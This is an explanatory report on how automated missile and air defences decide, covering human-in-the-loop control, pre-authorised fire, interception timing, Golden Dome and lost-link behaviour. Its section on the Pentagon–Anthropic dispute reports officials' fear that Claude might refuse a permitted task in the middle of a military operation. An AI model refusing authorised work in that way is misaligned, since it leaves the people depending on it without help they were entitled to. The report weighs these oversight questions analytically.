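# Decision Delay, Lost Communications and Pre-Authorised Responses in Autonomous Defence Systems

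## Background: how automated defences decide, and who can stop them

Automated defence systems detect an attack and respond to it with little or no fresh instruction from a person. The best known shoot down missiles, rockets and aircraft. Others protect tanks from anti-tank missiles or block malicious code on a computer network. Bell Laboratories and MIT's Radiation Laboratory invented the first automatic air defence system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that at least 89 countries had automatic air defences.

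Militaries rely on automated defences because a missile can arrive before a person understands what is happening, and because the connection to whoever holds authority may be down. Someone therefore authorises the response in advance. The system may act on that authorisation in a situation that person did not foresee, and its response may provoke a further response.

### One engagement, step by step

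An engagement is the use of a weapon against a particular target, from selecting the target to the weapon's effect on it. The Phalanx is an American radar-guided gun that serves as a warship's last line of defence against missiles. Its radar detects an object by its echo, then tracks it, using successive echoes to calculate its course and speed.

Next the computer classifies the object. SIPRI lists three tests for the Phalanx: whether the object is coming closer, whether its predicted path ends at the point the gun defends, and how fast it is moving. The gun engages only objects heading for that point at a speed between two limits, which the crew can change by hand. None of these tests establishes what the object is. Longer-range systems use more information. Crews load the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft to mark out zones where firing is safe, and many systems use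 identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio query and reply by which aircraft show that they are friendly. An aircraft that does not reply may still be friendly, because its transponder may be broken. Close-in guns rarely have IFF.

The next step is to decide what to fire at. If several threats arrive together, software ranks them by preset criteria. A close-in gun generally engages the most imminent threat first, while Israel's Iron Dome estimates where each rocket will land and whether it is worth intercepting. After the weapon fires, the sensors show whether the target needs a second shot.

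People play a limited part in this process. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues 28 air defence systems and sets out who does what at each stage. During detection and tracking, human operators do little but watch. During classification, they consult their rules of engagement (the orders on when they may use force) and help to judge whether the object is a threat. The command computer alone ranks the targets, and the operators then approve or supervise the shot. People exercise much of their control before any of this, when they set the speed limits, draw the safe zones and switch the system on.

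### In, on and out of the loop

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) sorts systems by what the machine does when it reaches the decision. With a human in the loop, it waits for a person to approve the engagement. With a human on the loop, it carries on unless a person vetoes. With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or veto in time.

Many air defence systems can switch between the first two modes. SIPRI assumes that close-in guns normally run with a human on the loop, and says that for the longer-range Patriot and Iron Dome the choice depends on the threat and the circumstances. Systems that protect armoured vehicles do not offer this choice. All 17 models in SIPRI's data run the whole sequence on their own, because even a system that reacted within 300 milliseconds could stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was fired from at least 400 metres away.

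The line between approval and veto is less clear than the labels imply. Bode and Watts use a five-step scale adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey: a person deliberates over the target, picks from a machine's list, approves the machine's choice, has a limited time to veto that choice, or has no part in it. They count the third step as "on the loop", whereas Scharre would call it "in the loop", because when the system runs at machine speed, approving a target that software has already picked becomes, in practice, a veto with a time limit. Operators also tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, a habit known as automation bias.

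Scharre cares most about the time between when a system begins to fail and when a person can correct it. This includes any communications delay and the time the person needs to notice the problem. If a person must approve each shot, they can stop a faulty weapon before it fires again. If a person only supervises the weapon, as a human "on the loop", the damage grows with the delay. With no supervision, the weapon might, at worst, keep engaging the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. Saying that a human is in the loop therefore means little without knowing how many seconds that person has and what is on their screen.

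Officials still rely on the phrase "in the loop". *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, reports that US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 contrasts current practice, in which a human initiates actions, with future systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". That wording does not specify which decisions are critical. The term "autonomous weapon" is no more settled, as Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The US does have a definition, however, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes. It covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without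 further operator intervention.

### Fixed rules and learned behaviour

The three Phalanx tests are fixed rules written by an engineer, and a crew can look up the speed below which an object will not draw fire. A system that learns derives its own dividing line from training examples. Because nobody wrote that line down, testers have to find it by trying cases. Writers disagree about whether "autonomous" covers both kinds of system. Bode and Watts call a function "autonomous" even if it only chooses among pre-programmed options based on sensor data, and they treat machine learning as a future possibility. An analysis in The Forge, an Australian Defence publication, reserves the term for systems that learn and adapt.

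According to Scharre, controlling any such machine requires the operator to be able to predict what it will do and to step in when it does something else. Learning mainly reduces the operator's ability to predict. Fixed rules can also be unsafe, because a machine that follows them does exactly what its programmers specified, even in situations they did not foresee. The American Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 worked from pre-programmed criteria.

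### Delay, lost links and permission given early

Decision latency is the delay between the event that calls for a response and the response itself. Britain's Rapier missile system took six seconds from detecting a target to launching, according to SIPRI. Latency must be shorter than the decision window, the time between first detection and the last moment a response can still work.

A lost link occurs when people lose the connection they use to supervise or command a system. The SW-4, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot, can detect when its datalink has gone, after which nobody on the ground can steer it. Under degraded communications, the links still work but are slow, intermittent, jammed or falsified. For example, an operator might spot a mistake and send an order to abort, but jamming could delay the order until the weapon has struck. In one respect this is worse than a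 lost link, because a crew can notice a dead link, but a late or false message may pass for a good one.

Pre-authorisation is permission given in advance for a system or unit to act when stated conditions are met. Feaver and Geers consider some form of the practice as old as warfare (*When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*). For centuries, naval commanders in particular sailed with orders for what to do when no message could reach them. A crew that puts a Phalanx into automatic mode gives the same kind of permission to a machine.

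Pre-authorising fire is still a human decision, only made early. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) note in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that when users activate an autonomous weapon, they do not know the specific target, or when and where the weapon will apply force. Suppose a captain authorises automatic fire at noon, with the day's flight plans loaded, and at three o'clock a storm diverts an airliner towards the ship. Somebody knows about the diversion by then, and the captain would want to know too, but the system can fire without any step at which that information could change the decision.

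Writing better conditions helps only up to a point. Narrow conditions may not cover the attack that comes, and loose ones leave too much to interpretation. Feaver and Geers expect the problem to be worse on computer networks, where attacks are so often novel that useful permissions may have to be loose. They also see an advantage in deciding early, because leaders can work out what they want deliberately, well before a crisis. But leaders who decide early have less information, so whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much the situation can change between the decision and the crisis.

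Inadvertent escalation occurs when an action widens or intensifies a conflict in a way the actor did not expect. In 2019 Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down an American RQ-4 surveillance drone. According to The Forge, Iranian decision-makers thought that destroying an uncrewed aircraft would change little, though this account of their thinking comes from outside analysts and deserves some caution. President Trump ordered a strike on Iran but cancelled it less than an hour before it was due, and the United States instead launched cyberattacks on Iranian radars and missile batteries. No system had malfunctioned; the Iranians meant to fire but misjudged what would follow.

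### Always and never

Nuclear weapons show most clearly why standing permissions are hard. In testimony to a US Senate committee, *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist Peter Feaver (2017) argued that nuclear forces must always be able to act when ordered, because an enemy who thinks a surprise attack could make them unusable has a strong reason to attack early in a crisis. He argued that they must also never act unless ordered, because a single accidental or unauthorised detonation could set off an exchange that threatens civilisation. War on the Rocks credits Feaver with the term "always/never" for this problem.

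A measure that serves one aim can harm the other. Permissive action links, which keep a warhead inert without the right code, help prevent unauthorised use ("never"), but they can also block an authorised strike ("always") if the people with the codes are dead or out of contact. Pre-delegation is a form of pre-authorisation that lets subordinate commanders use nuclear weapons without a fresh order from the top. It stops an enemy from paralysing the force by killing its leaders, but raises the chance that a confused or disobedient officer fires. Arceneaux argues that pre-delegating early in a crisis endangers stability between the two sides.

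Tighter control can lead to what Feaver calls a "paradox of control", in which restrictions that stop subordinates from doing their jobs push them into work-arounds that their superiors may not know about. He sees no permanent solution and says the balance needs adjusting as technology and enemies change. He thinks money spent on more decision time is among the best spent.

A ship's gun raises the same problem on a much smaller scale, since waiting for approval may let a missile hit the ship, and firing without approval may mean firing on friendly forces. Feaver and Geers doubt that the nuclear reasoning fits cyberattack well, since a country can survive most attacks on its networks, and the less harm a missed response would do, the weaker the case for the risk of authorising one in advance.

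### Three different responses

Public debate about "automatic response" often conflates interception, which stops the incoming weapon, counterstrike, which hits the launcher it came from, and retaliation, which punishes the state behind it. Interception requires knowing where the weapon is going, counterstrike where it came from, and retaliation who ordered the attack. Radar is good at determining where a weapon is going and can sometimes determine where it came from, but it cannot establish who gave the order. SIPRI notes that Israel's Trophy, which protects tanks, can calculate the shooter's position while it deals with the projectile. In such cases, the barrier between interception and counterstrike is in large part a rule rather than a lack of data.

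Attackers on computer networks are hard to identify. Feaver and Geers observe that most investigations of where malicious code came from end at a hacked and abandoned computer, but that a defender can isolate the code without knowing who sent it. Largely for this reason, they find advance permission easy to justify for blocking an attack and much harder to justify for hitting back. Interception still carries political risks. President Eisenhower worried about advance permission to fire nuclear air defence missiles because their use could threaten the territory of allies.

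Events on 10 February 2018 show how quickly one act can follow another. An armed Iranian drone entered Israeli airspace from Syria, and Israel shot it down. Israel then struck the Syrian airbase the drone had taken off from. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during that raid, and Israel went on to hit Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus until Russia intervened. The last round does not fit the scheme neatly, because Iran had sent the drone but Syria had shot down the jet. According to The Forge, Israeli leaders, not a machine, chose to go beyond interception. A permission that covered "responding to the drone" without specifying the response could have removed that choice.

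### What the evidence can support

Much of the relevant information is secret. SIPRI found too little information on rules of engagement to compare air defence systems in detail, and Feaver and Geers report that the public does not know whether any nuclear pre-delegation still exists in the United States. Declassified archives fill some gaps, but only decades later. Official policies set out what a government permits, which may differ from what a crew does when a radar contact is approaching.

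Analysts can use speed and distance to calculate a limit on the time available, but they cannot calculate how a crew will use it. Engineering and strategic analysis can identify how things can go wrong without establishing how often they do. Reports from the field come largely from armies and manufacturers that have an interest in how events are described.

Accident investigations have the richest detail on how people and machines work together, but they cover failures and leave out uneventful operations. Accounts of even a famous accident can conflict. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to SIPRI, the ship's computer system correctly reported that the aircraft was climbing and the crew misread the situation, but according to The Forge, the automated system itself misidentified the airliner.

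Experiments let a researcher change one thing at a time, but the players know that nobody will die. In war games and surveys by Erik Lin-Greenberg, which The Forge summarises, the loss of a drone drew milder retaliation than the loss of a crewed aircraft. The Forge contrasts that result with real incidents, such as the one in 2018, which it chose because they escalated. The two findings may not conflict, because commanders could react less to losing a drone and therefore send drones where they would never have risked a pilot.

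## Timing calculations: how many seconds a missile defender has

Four numbers are enough to estimate how long a missile defender can wait before firing. Suppose a radar first detects a missile at distance D, and the missile flies straight towards the radar at speed v. The interceptor, which may be a missile or a shell, flies at speed u. It must hit the incoming missile at least distance m from the radar, because wreckage from a closer hit could still do damage.

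The threat comes within distance m after (D − m)/v seconds. The interceptor needs m/u seconds to fly that far, so it has to leave that much earlier. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives the decision window, T:

T = (D − m(1 + v/u)) / v

The person who approves the shot has only part of T to decide. The radar needs time to work out the missile's course, and if that person is somewhere else, the link also takes time to carry the radar picture out and the order back.

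This example uses round numbers that describe no real weapon. D is 25 km, roughly the distance at which a missile skimming the waves comes over a warship's horizon. The nearest acceptable hit is at 2 km, the interceptor flies at 1,000 m/s, tracking takes 10 seconds and the link takes 4. Against a missile at 680 m/s, about twice the speed of sound, T is just under 32 seconds and the person has about 18 seconds to decide. Against a missile at 270 m/s, the person has about 69 seconds. If jamming raises the link delay to 20 seconds, the person has about 53 seconds against the slower missile and about 2 against the faster one.

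Each second of link delay leaves the person one second less to decide. Doubling the interceptor's speed gains only one second at this range, while detecting the fast missile 10 km further out gains almost 15. If the crew wants time for a second shot and needs 3 seconds to see whether the first interceptor missed, it must launch the first about 8 seconds sooner, which cuts the person's decision time from 18 seconds to 9. If six fast missiles arrive together and one person must approve every shot in turn, that person has about 3 seconds for each missile.

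The formula assumes straight flight, constant speed and prompt detection. The true window is often shorter because missiles weave and radars don't always detect them promptly.

### Ship guns, Patriot and long-range interception

Suppose a close-in gun's radar picks out the missile at 5 km, tracking takes 3 seconds, the shells fly at 1,000 m/s and the missile must be hit at least 500 m away. The crew is aboard, so there is no link delay. These numbers, again illustrative, leave about 3 seconds to decide against the fast missile and 13 against the slow one. Nobody can usefully approve each shot in 3 seconds, so the captain has to decide beforehand whether to switch the gun to automatic.

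Patriot batteries defend against both ballistic missiles and aircraft, but have much more time to respond to aircraft. Suppose a battery detects a target at 100 km, must hit it no nearer than 15 km, and fires an interceptor that averages 1,500 m/s, with the same 14 seconds for tracking and link. A ballistic missile at 1,500 m/s leaves about 33 seconds to decide, while an aircraft at 250 m/s leaves more than five minutes. The case for firing automatically at missiles therefore doesn't carry over to aircraft. But somebody has to tell the two apart first, and a crew whose screen shows an aircraft as a missile will believe it has only half a minute to decide.

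Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which have a range of more than 5,500 km, can leave defenders much more time. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study of whether the United States could stop a North Korean attack, gives a flight time of about 40 minutes from North Korea to Boston. The engines burn for the first three to five minutes. The warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, which is called the midcourse phase, and falls through the atmosphere in less than a minute.

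The existing American defence, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, attacks the warhead while it coasts. Satellites and radars detect a launch within a minute, other radars track the warhead and whatever the missile released with it, and fire control centres launch interceptors from Alaska or California. An interceptor travelling at 7.2 km/s covers 4,000 km in just over nine minutes. By this rough estimate, officers still have minutes to confer before they fire.

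People have much less say after launch. A person approves the launch, but the computer on the kill vehicle, the part of the interceptor that collides with the warhead, picks which object to hit, with limited help from the ground. The kill vehicle detects the objects ahead as points of light about a minute before impact and cannot make out their shapes until the last few seconds. If it picks the wrong one, the interceptor is wasted and the warhead gets through.

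More time has not made this a good defence. The American Physical Society counts 11 hits in 20 scripted tests since 1999 and thinks decoys would defeat the system. Operators would fire four or five interceptors at each object they could not identify, because firing, checking the result and firing again is still only a goal and has not been tested.

The decision window starts at detection, so a short phase of flight does not by itself mean a short window. A warhead's final descent is short, but sensors may have tracked the warhead for half an hour by then, and someone could approve a last shot well before it reaches the atmosphere.

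### Interception while the engine burns

Boost-phase interception means hitting a missile while its engine is still burning. Designers keep returning to the idea because the flame is bright and the missile has usually not yet released its warhead or decoys, but it leaves the defender very little time.

In *Golden Dome*, Lamb (2026), the physicist who chaired the American Physical Society's study, sets out a schedule for intercepting a missile while its rocket is still burning. He allows 30 seconds to detect the launch, 15 to compute a first trajectory, and another 30 to work out what kind of rocket it is and whether it is on a test, carrying a satellite or attacking. The interceptor then needs 45 to 75 seconds to arrive, for a total of 120 to 150 seconds. North Korea's Hwasong-18, a solid-fuel ICBM, needs to burn for 158 seconds to reach Seattle but only 137 to reach Fairbanks, so an interception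 that takes the full 150 seconds would be too late to protect Fairbanks.

The American Physical Society's timeline starts from the firing solution, a prediction of where the interceptor will meet the missile that is accurate enough to launch on. Modern sensors should produce one about 45 seconds after a solid-fuel missile lifts off, or 65 seconds for a slower liquid-fuel one. That is 15 to 20 seconds after the sensors detect the launch. To protect the whole continental United States, the interceptor must hit a solid-fuel Hwasong-18 within 145 seconds of the missile's launch, or a liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 within about 260. In the study, interceptors launch as soon as a solution exists, with no time allowed for a decision.

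In the study, "decision time" means any extra seconds spent checking whether the object is an ICBM, some other missile or a trick, and whether the defence is working properly. A system with zero decision time therefore skips these checks as well as the pause for a human decision.

Thirty seconds of it would be costly. For interceptors on ships or drones near North Korea, the wait shortens their reach by about 120 km against the Hwasong-15 and 135 km against the Hwasong-18. In the second case no safe place to put them remains, at least for the northern launch site that the study chose. In orbit, the price is more interceptors:

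| Attack | Interceptors needed if they fire at once | If the system allows 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| Four Hwasong-15s | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

The constellation needs many interceptors because each one spends most of its time over the wrong part of the Earth, and one must always be within reach. Less flying time shortens an interceptor's reach, and the area it covers shrinks with roughly the square of that reach. A solid-fuel missile leaves so little flying time that losing 30 seconds of it more than doubles the number of interceptors needed.

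These estimates are optimistic because they assign one interceptor to each missile and leave Alaska and some northern cities undefended. Lamb's abstract *The "Golden Dome"* (2026) says 4,000 interceptors are needed to counter a single solid-fuel ICBM if the defender has 30 seconds to assess it. His seminar talk raises the number to about 6,000 for a launch from anywhere in the world.

Supporters reply that reaching space has become cheaper. At a panel that CSIS, a Washington think tank, published as *Golden Dome One Year In* (2026), Kari Bingen said that launch costs had fallen at least tenfold since the studies of the early 2000s. Cheaper launches can't make a missile's engine burn longer, but they let a country afford more interceptors, and with more interceptors it can wait longer before it fires. How much longer depends on its budget. Lamb cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate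 of about $540 billion over 20 years for 2,000 interceptors, the same number that waiting an extra half minute adds to the defence against a single Hwasong-18.

The American Physical Society also says that better sensors and machine learning might save time, though nobody has yet calculated how much. An adversary can cancel that gain by using missiles that burn for less time. Lamb notes that a missile fired from a submarine near the United States might burn for only 100 seconds, which on his schedule leaves the interceptor 25 seconds to fly, and that in 1985 American engineers were describing ICBM designs that would burn for less than a minute.

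Forecast International's *The AI Challenge* puts the time the crew has to decide and intercept at about three minutes, which is close to the full burn time of a solid-fuel missile. Detection, tracking and the interceptor's flight take up nearly all of those three minutes.

### Golden Dome

President Trump ordered work on Golden Dome, a missile shield for United States territory, on 27 January 2025. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) quote the order's demand for space-based interceptors "capable of boost-phase intercept", which they consider an expensive and brittle way to defend the country. The order also calls for defence against cruise missiles, drones and aircraft from any adversary.

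Much of Golden Dome's design is secret or undecided. At the CSIS panel in February 2026, the missile defence scholar Tom Karako called it an initiative rather than a single system. He said Congress had set aside almost $25 billion, including $5.6 billion for space-based interceptors, but very little of it was under contract. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome Czar Studying Architecture Options*, General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, told a conference that his first task was to connect the command systems of existing defences. The Space Force plans to demonstrate the space-based interceptors by 2028.

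Officials have said more about automation than about who will approve a shot. Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025) describes briefing slides that include an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept", which the officials did not explain, and that list communication lags between detecting a target and hitting it as a problem. It was a contractor, Dan Wald of Booz Allen Hamilton, who spoke of moving people from "in the loop" to "on the loop", at a symposium the same week. He had in mind software that recommends which interceptor to fire, with a crew of two instead of a dozen. By Scharre's definitions, a crew that must accept a recommendation before anything fires is still in the loop, so whether Wald's crew would be on the loop depends on what the system does if they do not respond.

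Major General Frank Lozano, who oversees the Army's missile programmes, told Defense News that the Army wanted AI in fire control, fewer operators and "more autonomously operated systems" (*Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome*, 2025). His method is to list what each operator does now, identify the data behind each decision, write down the rule that links the data to the decision, and code it. At certain "trigger points" the software would have to detect that it lacked the authority to decide and pass the decision back to a person.

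Lozano is describing pre-authorisation with exceptions, and its safety depends on where the Army puts those trigger points, where a human must decide. A trigger point during a boost-phase interception would be useless, because nobody could answer in time. The programme would then have to choose whether the machine fires without an answer or lets the missile go.

The Army is also looking at batteries that crews control remotely. Trimble's *U.S. Army Scrutinizing Autonomous Ground Defenses For Golden Dome* gives the example of defences around Los Angeles run from a base 250 miles away in Nevada. A radio signal covers that distance in little more than a thousandth of a second. Any significant delay would come from the networks and people in between, and from an enemy who interferes with them.

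### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In late 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, entered a contract dispute over who gives permission and when. According to Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, four AI companies, including Anthropic, had signed defence contracts worth up to $200 million each that July. Defence and security agencies reportedly used Claude for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations. Anthropic ruled out two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

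Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, took over its AI work in August 2025 and thought such terms were too restrictive. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reports that in early December Michael asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to suppose that hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, were heading for the United States and that Claude could help to stop them. Michael asked whether Anthropic would refuse because of its rule on autonomous weapons.

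Sources disagree about Amodei's answer. People familiar with the administration told Albergotti that Amodei wanted the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during the attack. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, a defence official similarly says Amodei replied that officials could call and the company would work it out. In that version, the attack involves an ICBM instead of hypersonic missiles, and the meeting takes place in January. Anthropic called the story "patently false" and said that every draft of its proposed contract had allowed missile defence "and similar uses". Most of the witnesses are unnamed and all of them are aligned with one side of the dispute, so outsiders cannot establish what Amodei said.

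The offer of an exception is better supported, because Michael himself describes it. In SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he recalls giving Anthropic scenarios over three months of talks. Anthropic offered one exception for the hypersonic missile and another for a drone swarm. Cyber operations were already among Claude's uses. Michael rejected this approach, saying he could not predict everything the military might want from AI over the next 20 years. He wanted a contract for "all lawful uses".

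A second episode hardened Michael's view. After American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir, the contractor through which the military used Claude, whether the model had played a part. Anthropic called the question routine, but Michael took it as a warning. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) quotes him wondering what would happen if "some refusal happened" during the next operation.

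On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Amodei repeated that Claude could help automate missile defence but would not give up the two restrictions. He argued that current AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and would put troops and civilians at risk. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk, which bars its products from defence contracts. Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the terms.

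Days later, Michael made his fullest case on a podcast. He said the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, and that a human operator may be unable to pick out the target by eye. He argued that letting a machine do it would be low-risk, because the engagement happens in space and "you're just trying to hit something that's trying to get you". He also asked who could object to a laser that shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers.

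The courts have disagreed. Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September the appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld a second designation, under a different law, by two to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and cause deaths, whether or not Anthropic meant any harm. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent.

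Anthropic asked the court to reconsider in October. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the Pentagon had made its decision first and found reasons for it afterwards. The challenge was still open on 13 November 2026, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warned contractors that using Claude exposed them to legal risk.

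### Permission settled before the launch

If Amodei did tell officials to call, his answer would not work, because 90 seconds is too short to negotiate with a supplier. But a clause agreed in advance would take none of that time, and both sides say that Anthropic offered one. The hypothetical therefore gives no reason to prefer "all lawful uses" to a contract with an exception for missile defence, since both would give permission before a missile is launched.

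Michael's point about the next 20 years is a better argument. A list of exceptions will miss something, and in a war engineers may need to adapt a system in days. Still, most new weapons take years to build and test, which is long enough to amend a contract. His fear of refusals is also reasonable, but allowing "all lawful uses" doesn't prevent them, because a model can refuse a task that its maker's contract allows. Testing and a backup would help more, and Michael himself said he wanted several suppliers for redundancy.

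If current models are too unreliable to control weapons, Anthropic also needs to explain why they are reliable enough to automate missile defence. One answer is that a false shot at empty sky does less harm than a false shot at a crowd. That is fair for some systems but less convincing for boost-phase interception. It is also unclear what a language model would contribute in those 90 seconds. Forecast International thinks other technologies are probably better at calculating trajectories, doubts that enough data exists to train a model to recognise an attack, and advises against any design that relies on AI alone.

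The 90 seconds roughly match only the boost phase of a missile's flight. There are 92 seconds between Lamb's first trajectory estimate and the moment a Hwasong-18 could reach Fairbanks, and the interceptor needs 45 to 75 of them. A hypersonic weapon fired from China would be in the air for about half an hour, though one launched from a nearby ship or submarine would arrive sooner. Because other layers of the defence could try to intercept the missile later, an uncertain operator has a reason to hold fire in the boost phase. That reason is weaker if decoys make the later layers as ineffective as the American Physical Society believes.

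Midcourse interception leaves time to approve each shot, and Patriot against ballistic missiles is borderline. Boost-phase interception and last-ditch defence of a ship or base leave no time, so permission has to come beforehand. This is especially true when many missiles arrive together, a case for which US policy makes an exemption. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* argues that such systems should record their observations and confidence levels, the options they scored, and the software version in use. Otherwise nobody can work out afterwards whether the rule or the data was bad.

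Michael's claim of low risk assumes that the object is an attacking missile, but in the boost phase the system still has to establish that. A rocket in its first minute may be carrying a satellite or flying a test. If sensors track 200 foreign launches a year and the software misclassifies one in a thousand as an attack, a system left on automatic would fire on a peaceful rocket about once every five years. These numbers are illustrative, but peaceful launches are common and nuclear missile attacks have so far not happened, so even a very accurate system could fire mostly in error.

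Governments could reduce the danger by announcing launches in advance and loading the details into the system, much as air defence crews load flight plans, but an attacker could then disguise a missile as an announced launch. Allowing automatic fire only during a crisis would avoid most peacetime errors but leave the country open to a surprise attack, one of the threats the shield is meant to stop. An adversary could also launch cheap decoy rockets to use up the interceptors.

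Interceptors based near North Korea would in most cases hit a missile bound for the United States over Chinese territory, according to the American Physical Society. A hit may stop the engine without destroying the warhead, which could then come down in China, Russia or Canada and explode. The Society notes that this would happen during a nuclear war, probably over thinly populated land. But if the rocket was a satellite launcher mistaken for a missile, the interception would take place in peacetime and could itself start a war.

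Supporters of missile defence say that it gives leaders time, an argument made in the Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* and by the retired general Daniel Karbler at the CSIS panel. Lamb, by contrast, says that boost-phase defence would cut decision time in a crisis to tens of seconds. These claims concern different decisions. A shield that worked could let a president wait before striking back, even if the decision to fire the interceptors had taken seconds.

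These timing calculations do not support automatic retaliation. The time for interception ends when the missile burns out or arrives. Retaliation can come hours or days later if forces and someone with authority to use them survive, and the delay leaves time to find out who ordered the attack. The pressure to retaliate quickly comes from the fear that the attack will destroy those forces or kill those leaders first, and protecting them would also reduce that pressure. The Pentagon told the Washington Post that its policy keeps a human in the loop for every decision to use nuclear weapons. Press accounts of the Anthropic dispute blur the distinction between interception and retaliation by using "counterstrike" and "counterattack" to mean interception.

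## Engineering analysis: what a weapon does when its link fails

The calculations so far assume that messages get through, even if slowly. When the link fails, an uncrewed weapon has only the instructions its designers and commanders gave it before launch.

People use the link to send new orders, veto an attack and recall a weapon already on its way. They also use it to share information from other sources, such as a flight plan or another radar's track, which can correct a wrong identification that the weapon's own sensors would not reveal.

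### How links degrade

Delay is the mildest failure. According to ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, delays are common where equipment at the front lacks computing power and buffers data instead of sending it live. Suppose video reaches the operator 3 seconds late and an order takes 2 seconds to get back. A vehicle moving at 20 m/s travels 100 metres between the moment shown in the video and the moment the order arrives. The operator loses the ability to veto a strike first, because a veto must arrive before a deadline. A recall may still work if the weapon has minutes left to fly.

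Hills, weather and distance cause dropouts, during which the operator has no control over the weapon. A link can also fail in only one direction. If the weapon stops receiving, the operator may watch an attack without being able to stop it. If it stops transmitting, the operator can still send a veto but has no information from the weapon on which to base one.

Jamming blocks a signal with noise, and the enemy chooses when and where to do it. *Control Challenges for Resilient Control Systems* (2020) describes a group of mobile robots whose operator does not know how many links an attacker can jam. At each step, the operator looks for the arrangement of robots that would stay best connected after the worst attack the operator has planned for. This protects the group only against attacks no larger than the operator anticipated, and robots that stay close enough to keep spare links can cover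 less ground.

Spoofing replaces a true signal with a false one, such as a forged order to attack. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) lists a system obeying enemy operators among the problems designers should consider. It recommends that a weapon fire only after receiving two independent, validated messages in the right order, each from a separate action by the controller. This makes an order to fire harder to forge, but it does not help a real veto get through jamming.

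Losing satellite navigation leaves the command link intact but makes the weapon's position uncertain. A jammed receiver gives no position, so the weapon has to estimate one from its speed and heading, and the error grows with time. A spoofed receiver gives a wrong position with no sign that it is wrong. The weapon may then leave its permitted area while its software calculates that it is still inside.

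### What the weapon does next

The Department of Defense guide recommends that an uncrewed system revert to a safe state after losing contact for a set time, and that the control station alert the operator at once. It defines a safe state as one whose risk is acceptable in the circumstances, so having weapons armed is unsafe during transport but safe while the system is engaging a target. Designers are therefore left to work out which behaviour is safe for each system and mission.

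Designers also have to choose how long the system waits before it responds to a lost link. A drone flying at 30 m/s covers 1.8 km in a minute, so a one-minute timer lets it fly that far under its old orders. With a two-second timer, the drone might abandon its mission whenever it passes behind a hill.

Returning to base suits a reusable drone with a clear route and reliable positioning. But friendly air defences may mistake an unexpected armed drone for an attacker, and an enemy may follow the drone back to its crew. The guide lists unsafe returns as a concern and recommends letting operators set alternative recovery points before or during the mission. A munition that destroys itself on impact may be unable to land.

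Loitering, or circling until the link comes back, works for short dropouts, but it burns fuel and exposes the aircraft to attack. The designer must still decide what happens when the fuel runs low. In one of the guide's examples, a drone on a fixed flight pattern meets another aircraft and needs an order to break off. With the link down, nobody can send that order, so the drone has to detect and avoid the other aircraft on its own.

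A drone that holds fire when its link fails can still fly, watch and record. This is a sound default for a drone that searches for targets, because it protects anyone it might have attacked by mistake. If a gun that guards a ship has the same default, the crew may die.

A weapon that loses its link can also finish an attack that a person has already approved. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine Operational Realities from Ukraine's Frontline* reports that full autonomy remains rare and that most systems use autonomy to guide the final approach, navigate through jamming or avoid collisions. Finishing the attack is reasonable when the weapon is seconds away from a parked vehicle. The risk is higher when the target can drive off, because the weapon's tracker may switch to a similar vehicle nearby.

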